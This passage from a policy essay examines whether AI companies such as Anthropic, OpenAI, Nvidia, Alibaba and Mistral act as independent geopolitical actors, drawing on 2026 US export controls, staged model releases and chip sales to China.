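The government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed export licences (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that access would return, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards.

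The reversal was at most a partial victory for Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the controls only after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. American businesses had also lost access to the models, and allied leaders had met Trump at the G7 summit in the meantime, so others besides Amodei had reason to want the order lifted. Anthropic could argue and bargain, but it could not serve foreign customers while the controls were in force.

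### Requests that are hard to refuse

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 models in stages (Quartz (2026)). On 26 June OpenAI opened them to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback, and Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

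OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presents this as a short-term step towards a wider release, and argues that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. No law is known to have required it, and an executive order of 2 June had asked companies only for voluntary early access to their models.

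But the government made the request two weeks after showing what it could do to a company without its consent. As RUSI observes, the government can also command what a company offers voluntarily. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's worries about hacking, because it feared an export order, or because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a full release. Its compliance fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence of how much discretion the company had, much weaker than a refusal would have been.

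The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, raises the same difficulty. In December the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic had already wanted outside evaluation, so it gave up little by agreeing. It was also still in court against the Pentagon, which suggests that a company can fight one part of its government while making promises to another.

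### Wishes and orders

AI companies can act against their home state's wishes unless the state issues a binding order. Anthropic rejected a demand from Hegseth that lacked the force of law, and he never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic still has discretion after the June episode, but the government can take it away within hours.

A defender of the companies might reply that states also give in to stronger powers and still have foreign policies, as Finland did when it avoided provoking the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The comparison is only partly apt, because Finland's government could have defied Moscow and remained lawful, whereas similar defiance by Anthropic's managers would have broken the law that governs them.

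American companies are also freer to withhold their models than to supply them. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers without asking Washington, which had no reason to object, but it could not keep supplying a hospital in Lyon after the Commerce Department had forbidden it. An AI company's independent foreign policy therefore consists mostly of refusing customers, and even that becomes expensive when the customer is its own government.

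### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips for China

A company that lobbies for export controls is trying to shape its home state's foreign policy. It has its own policy on the matter only if it also acts independently. Chip sales to China illustrate the difference well, because two American companies have wanted opposite policies on them.

Anthropic wants Washington to keep powerful AI chips out of China, while Nvidia, which designs most of them, wants to sell them there. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American export controls a failure. He argued that they had lost American companies a large market and pushed China to develop its own chips. He also argued that the United States would be better off if the world's developers, including Chinese ones, built on American technology.

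The American government tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. In July, after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. At Davos the following month, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

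Each company's argument suits its business, but neither was repeating an official line, since that line kept changing. Huang seems to have been the more persuasive of the two in 2025, but he had to persuade the president, and he got a licence that Nvidia had to pay for. He also needed Beijing's cooperation, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

Nvidia, like Anthropic with its ban, has gone beyond lobbying. It repeatedly designed chips that fell just below the legal limits, which the US government had not ordered and came to oppose. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip this way, she would restrict the new one the next day. Nvidia could therefore follow its own China policy only until officials changed the rule.

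### Chinese and French companies

Chinese AI companies have less room to defy their government than American ones. Rules in force since 2023 require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and many of these services need a security assessment before they launch. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A Chinese company is very unlikely to openly refuse the army, as Anthropic did, and then sue the defence minister.

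Their products, however, are much harder for any government to recall, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Lutnick's letter ended access to Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but no letter could do the same to Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. RUSI describes Qwen as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

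Open models give China influence but little power to coerce. Foreign engineers become used to Chinese models, which may also spread the political limits built into their training to other countries. But Alibaba cannot threaten to cut Singapore off from a model it already has. Alibaba could only withhold the next one, and Beijing could order it to. Publishing a model's weights therefore weakens the developer's claim to be a geopolitical actor, because the developer can no longer withdraw access.

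France's Mistral AI also publishes the weights of many of its models. France needs Mistral more than the United States needs any one developer, and President Macron has urged the French to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general AI models in the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister advising Mistral, had campaigned for lighter rules. Mistral may well have influenced the French government, though the government had its own reasons to protect one of Europe's few contenders in AI.

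No known dispute has tested whether Mistral would defy Paris. A European ministry that uses Mistral's models is safe from an order like the one of 12 June because the company is not American. The ministry is less safe from American policy in general, because Mistral trains and runs its models on Nvidia chips, whose export Washington controls.

### New powers or licensed instruments?

Those who see AI companies as new powers point to how governments treat them. Axios compared the companies to nation states after the G7 summit, and Newman wrote that they had reached the geopolitical table before the middle powers. Hegseth gave one of the most extreme descriptions when he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in those decisions beyond its two limits on use.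 Even so, the accusation shows that a cabinet member was not treating the company as an ordinary contractor.

Others think AI companies operate by government permission. RUSI argues that the June order directly shows the control the United States can exert over any AI developer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, who calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also describes an informal licensing regime and complains that it has no consistent rules.

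The second view is more accurate about what American companies may supply abroad, but it exaggerates if it implies that they only carry out instructions. A licence holder knows what the government allows, whereas Anthropic had no way of knowing on 9 June that it would not be allowed to sell Fable 5 to foreigners on 12 June. Officials who intervene by sudden letter leave companies to make their own decisions most of the time. Some of those decisions, such as who received Mythos first, mattered to other states before any official had a view on them.

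Anthropic therefore has a narrow foreign policy of its own. It mainly concerns China and works by exclusion, and Anthropic can maintain it because the US government either agrees with it or has not forbidden it. There is less evidence that OpenAI has a foreign policy of its own. It has an extensive programme abroad and has complained about restrictions, but it has not publicly pursued a policy towards a foreign state that the US government opposed.

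Foreign governments seem to worry about Washington at least as much as about the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the June cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent foreign customers looking for alternatives to American technology, and he expects the embargo to have a similar effect. Many of the projects began before June, and few are likely to match the best American models soon. Governments that fund them anyway are protecting themselves in case Washington cuts off access without leaving the decision to them or the American company.
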